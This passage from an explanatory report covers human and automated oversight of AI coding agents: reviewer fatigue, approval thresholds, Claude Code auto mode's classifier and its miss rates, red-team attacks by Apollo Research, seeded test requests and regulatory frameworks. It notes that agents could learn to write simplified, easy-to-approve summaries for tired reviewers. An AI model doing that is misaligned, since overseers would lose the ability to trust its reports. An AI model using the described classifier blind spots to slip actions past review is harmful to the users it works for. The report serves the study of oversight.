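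Three participants used a veto system, in which the computer armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds. They had fewer routine tasks but still failed to notice some aircraft that needed attention. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% for this group, and by up to 67% for groups with other kinds of help. Under heavy load, the people who struggled most had a display that highlighted future busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention.

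Reductions of 36% to 67% would bring the 11 agents down to between about four and seven. This estimate is very rough, because each kind of help had only three users and the task was nothing like approving commands. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as giving an upper limit, not a prediction. They also cite earlier studies in which people's performance dropped noticeably once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A reviewer who can answer 30 requests an hour reaches that point at 21, so the reviewer in the queue example, who receives 24, would already be past it.

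Developers who run several coding agents at once tend to have somewhat fewer. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a Microsoft research organisation. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one user who described giving small, separate tasks to 20 cloud sessions.

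These developers had the same difficulty as the aircraft operators. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but the developers missed them most consistently. Some didn't realize an agent had been waiting for them until they switched windows. The figure of three agents doesn't reflect attention alone, because other things also limited the number, especially the need to find tasks that wouldn't interfere with one another.

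Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer, and includes tools for planning and keeping records. In a test with 16 developers, people using it completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. They reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. They still had to work out whether each agent was doing the right thing.

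## How many requests should reach a person, and how can reviewers be tested?

A better dashboard helps reviewers find waiting requests but doesn't reduce the number they have to answer. To do that, a company has to let software allow or block some actions without asking anyone. Asking reviewers less often saves time, and it could also stop more harm if their judgment gets worse as requests accumulate.

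### How extra review could let more harm through

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper, uses a simulation to quantify that possibility. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the software scored it too low or because the reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions run without review, but it gives the reviewer more to do.

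The simulated reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of refusing a dangerous request. It depends on the request's position in the reviewer's workload, *ℓ*, and on a capacity, *C*:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each additional request. It is 50% at the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

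Emre Turan, the paper's only author, ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Most were hard cases, such as installing a package, deleting a folder that only looks important, or running a deletion command disguised by encoding. Turan labelled 42 actions safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. He counted the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others.

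| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones got through. Sending all 125 let about 47 through, because the extra requests pushed dangerous ones later in the sequence, where the reviewer was less likely to catch them. For example, ten more safe requests can move a dangerous one from 30th place, where the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching it, to 40th, where the chance is 70%.

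Under the formula, the order of requests matters as much as their number. Adding a request at the end can't make the reviewer less reliable on earlier ones, and the reviewer still has a 20% chance of catching it if it is dangerous. So if the software showed the riskiest requests first, sending everything would do at least as well as sending only some. Software can sort a batch, but it can't sort requests that haven't arrived yet. For batches, the simulation therefore supports putting risky requests first more strongly than it supports leaving the others out.

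The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to real people. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a human study. Real reviewers are unlikely to start out perfect, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Not all reviewers decline so quickly. English breast-screening readers kept finding cancers at a steady rate through as many as 200 cases. The formula also has no term for time or rest, so 125 requests in an hour tire the simulated reviewer as much as 125 in a week.

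The 64% figure shouldn't guide anyone's settings, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. With that mix, any policy that sends less than 66% of actions to a person must let some dangerous ones run unseen. Where one request in a hundred is harmful, a good filter could send far fewer. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed action from the "block" group as 50 times as bad as a needless question, the same data favoured asking about almost everything.

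People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. To test this, Turan had language models label the 125 actions in three roles. The "pragmatic" role labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" role only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Human labellers might agree more or less than the models did. Fewer than half as many actions count as dangerous under the pragmatic labels as under the cautious ones, which could change the best share of requests to send to a person a lot.

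### Letting software answer most requests

Automated screening keeps routine requests away from the reviewer. Anthropic describes three routes an action can take in Claude Code's auto mode:

- Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run immediately. So do actions under a narrow standing permission, such as one for a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program.
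- Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to the 0.4% reported earlier, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

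At those rates, if an agent proposed 1,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, the fast filter would flag about 85 of the harmless actions and 9.3 of the harmful ones, on average. The full classifier would block about 4 harmless actions and 8.3 harmful ones. A company could replace the model's second stage with a person who reviews the 94 flagged actions. To block as many harmful actions as the full classifier, that person would have to refuse roughly 89% of the harmful ones they saw. A careful specialist might manage this, but the reviewers in the experiments described earlier fell far short of that rate.

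The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps malicious text on a web page away from the classifier. It also excludes useful facts. In the month-old backup case, the evidence that newer copies were corrupt would appear in a tool's output. The classifier might still block the deletion because nobody could undo it, but it would lack the evidence that made this deletion worse than others. Anthropic has since given it some of these facts, such as whether a project contains uncommitted work that a command could discard.

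In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

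When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. If the run has no screen on which to ask the user, the program ends instead. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had at least one block.

Auto mode has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as an optional research preview for teams. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. A classifier will then answer requests that many people who don't write software would otherwise have seen.

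### Comparing the two modes in real use

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity tested.

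Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each mode triggers a flag. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally harmful. That could happen if, for example, attempts that the classifier blocked also tended to trigger flags. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

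People with riskier work may also have kept manual approval. But auto mode sessions can run for longer without interruption, which gives an agent more chances to do harm, so comparing harm per action might favour auto mode even more. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will undercount the harm that auto mode lets through. A trial that randomly assigned willing users to a mode, and had people check a sample of the grades, would deal with most of these problems.

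Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier at Anthropic's invitation. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and suggested improvements. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. This is good evidence that the changes helped with more than the attacks Anthropic had seen, but the miss rate for ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

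Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, instead of using auto mode, when Claude is making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. People would then review only the few requests that matter most.

### Keeping people able to judge

That arrangement may be hard to sustain. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and argues that current designs weaken the abilities people need to oversee them.

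Their argument starts with the reviewer's workload. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can absorb them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to notice a mistake.

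Training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired reviewer's quick approval will reward whatever the agent had just done. Agents could then learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

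The paper is a position paper, and its evidence on lost skills comes mostly from other settings, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Its account of how developers take shortcuts is more relevant. Nobody has yet followed reviewers of agents' requests for a year to see whether their judgment declines. But the worry is plausible, especially for a system like auto mode, in which people get little practice before they face a hard case.

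As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose "cognitive scaffolding", or support for the reviewer's thinking. Developers would build some of it into the product. A reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a consequential action. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. This form of batch review is safe only if the changes stay in draft until the reviewer has seen them.

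Employers would supply the rest through breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and keep reviewers independent of anyone who benefits from approval. That independence is hard for a developer working alone to achieve, because they started the agent and want the job finished.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations alone will help, because people seldom read them closely and a wrong explanation can mislead. They acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

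Like auto mode, Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would use automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgment and keep people's attention for the rest. The two approaches differ in how they deal with careless approval. Anthropic mainly moves decisions to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want to help reviewers do the job better.

If the reviewer in the queue example spent an extra minute on each request, they would answer 20 an hour instead of 30. With 24 requests arriving each hour, the queue would grow all day. Extra care works only if fewer requests reach the reviewer or the agents slow down.

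### Testing reviewers with planted requests

A company can't judge its reviewers from real requests alone, because it seldom learns which approvals were mistakes. It can learn more by mixing in seeded test items, which are requests it knows to be bad and will never execute. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this method once per person, but a company could use it continuously.

Airports already test baggage screeners with fake threats. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real luggage, tells screeners whether they caught the item, and records their scores. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise hardly ever see one or find out how well they perform. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, under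 EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected items, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These rates are much higher than those in the agent experiments, but airport screeners have training, certification and a single well-defined task. It is also impossible to tell from these figures how much of the performance is due to the testing.

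The images have to look real for the scores to mean much, because screeners who recognise a test may catch it without being equally good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the extra missed items in the sample, the researchers found that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images that showed the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

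Seeded approval requests could fail in the same way. If every test is a request to delete an entire disk, reviewers will learn to refuse only that. Tests should resemble the mistakes that agents really make, such as paying a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday or deleting the only working backup. They should also come at varied times and in the usual format.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests testing reviewers with replayed near misses as well as invented failures. Someone first judges the replayed case with plenty of time and information to establish the right answer. The company then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal load. A large gap suggests that reviewers need more time or better information, not just a warning to concentrate.

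The software needs to keep seeded test requests separate from real actions so that an approved test can't run. If a test replaces the text of a real request, the reviewer has not answered the real one. It is better to add an extra request and tell the reviewer afterwards that it was a test.

Measuring one person accurately takes many tests. If a reviewer refuses 8 out of 10 seeded items, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either way takes around 60 tests. With one test per 50 real requests, the reviewer would have to answer 3,000 requests, or about three weeks' work at 24 an hour. A company can learn about a whole team sooner by pooling the results, but it should hesitate to blame an individual for two or three misses.

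Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test a break, a change of task or retraining. A missed test is a weak signal, but this response is sensible because an unnecessary break does little harm.

### Other measures, and why each can mislead

Seeded items test reviewers only on mistakes somebody thought to include, so companies can also track how reviewers behave on real requests. Reid and colleagues list queue age, approvals per hour, time per request, and how often reviewers overrule the agent, along with the share of seeded errors they catch. Each of these measures can change for good reasons as well as bad ones.

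| Measure | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | It falls while approvals stay the same | The requests are simpler or the screen is clearer |
| Refusal rate | It falls over several weeks | The agents propose fewer bad actions |
| Age of the oldest request | It rises | The reviewer is investigating a difficult case |
| Seeded items refused | The share falls | The latest tests are harder |

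A number that looks good can be just as misleading. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading will keep the queue short. A request may stay on the screen for ten minutes because the reviewer is considering it or because they have stepped away.

The measures are more useful together. If refusals fall but reviewers still catch the seeded items, the agents have probably improved. If reviewers refuse fewer requests, catch fewer seeded items and spend less time on each request, they are probably paying less attention. If they spend longer and still miss the seeded items, they may lack the knowledge or information to judge them. A company would respond differently in each case, and it couldn't distinguish between them using the refusal rate alone.

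Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex requests. Average review time can hide this, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every request can have the same average as one who spends five seconds on most and several minutes on a few. The second reviewer is using their time better, provided they pick the right requests.

Any of these figures can also stop being useful once it becomes a target. If managers require reviewers to refuse at least 5% of requests, reviewers can meet the target by refusing harmless ones. Detailed timing is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Managers could later use it to judge productivity, which gives reviewers who expect this a reason to hurry.

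### Slowing the agents down

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If requests exceed it, the system must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. A company would then notice an overload because work would be delayed, whereas without a limit reviewers might just spend less time on each review and miss more mistakes.

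The 70% workload mark from the aircraft research is a starting point, but the right limit will differ between tasks. A company can look for its own limit by varying the load from day to day and comparing how many seeded items reviewers catch. It could then set the limit below the point where their performance drops. This would also replace the assumed capacity in Turan's simulation with a measured one.

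Where possible, the limit should pause agents before they make new requests rather than let existing requests expire. If requests expired, the timeout default would decide them instead of a reviewer. Some agents can't pause safely halfway through a job, so the software needs a record of which agents can.

Managers will be tempted to raise the limit because human review is expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer service agent, and language model usage 20% to 25%. The estimate is second-hand and covers one kind of agent, but it suggests why a rule that slows agents would need protection from the people who pay for them.

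Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions where possible. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people even when software could make them, so that people keep the skills they need for review.

### What official rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Many everyday coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

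The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. An amending law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum batch size, a minimum review time or a default for unanswered requests. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can. A company could give a reviewer a stop button and a training course and still send more requests than anyone could read. Seeded tests and load records would be better evidence of effective oversight than the button or the course.

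Singapore's guidance is more specific about approval requests. The government launched it in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. The version updated in June, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It recommends that a person approve:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
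- irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions and payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything else for which the user wants to be asked, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA advises companies to keep requests short and make the risk clear, instead of showing reviewers long logs. A reviewer might edit a complex plan before approving it, or give a written reason before deciding on a high-risk action. IMDA also advises companies to audit their reviewers by tracking how often they overrule agents and how quickly they respond, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. It treats a low refusal rate or a short response time as a possible sign of trouble but gives no figure for either.

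IMDA recommends denying an action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it. This suits most irreversible actions, though an agent halfway through a database migration would still need a safe fallback.

The framework's example is CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, which would help with the unreadable one-line scripts that other agents show. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. Tencent's example is a command that once fetched a web page and now also writes an unexpected file. The permanent permission is only as safe as the software's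 ability to detect such changes, and the example includes no figures on how often it does.
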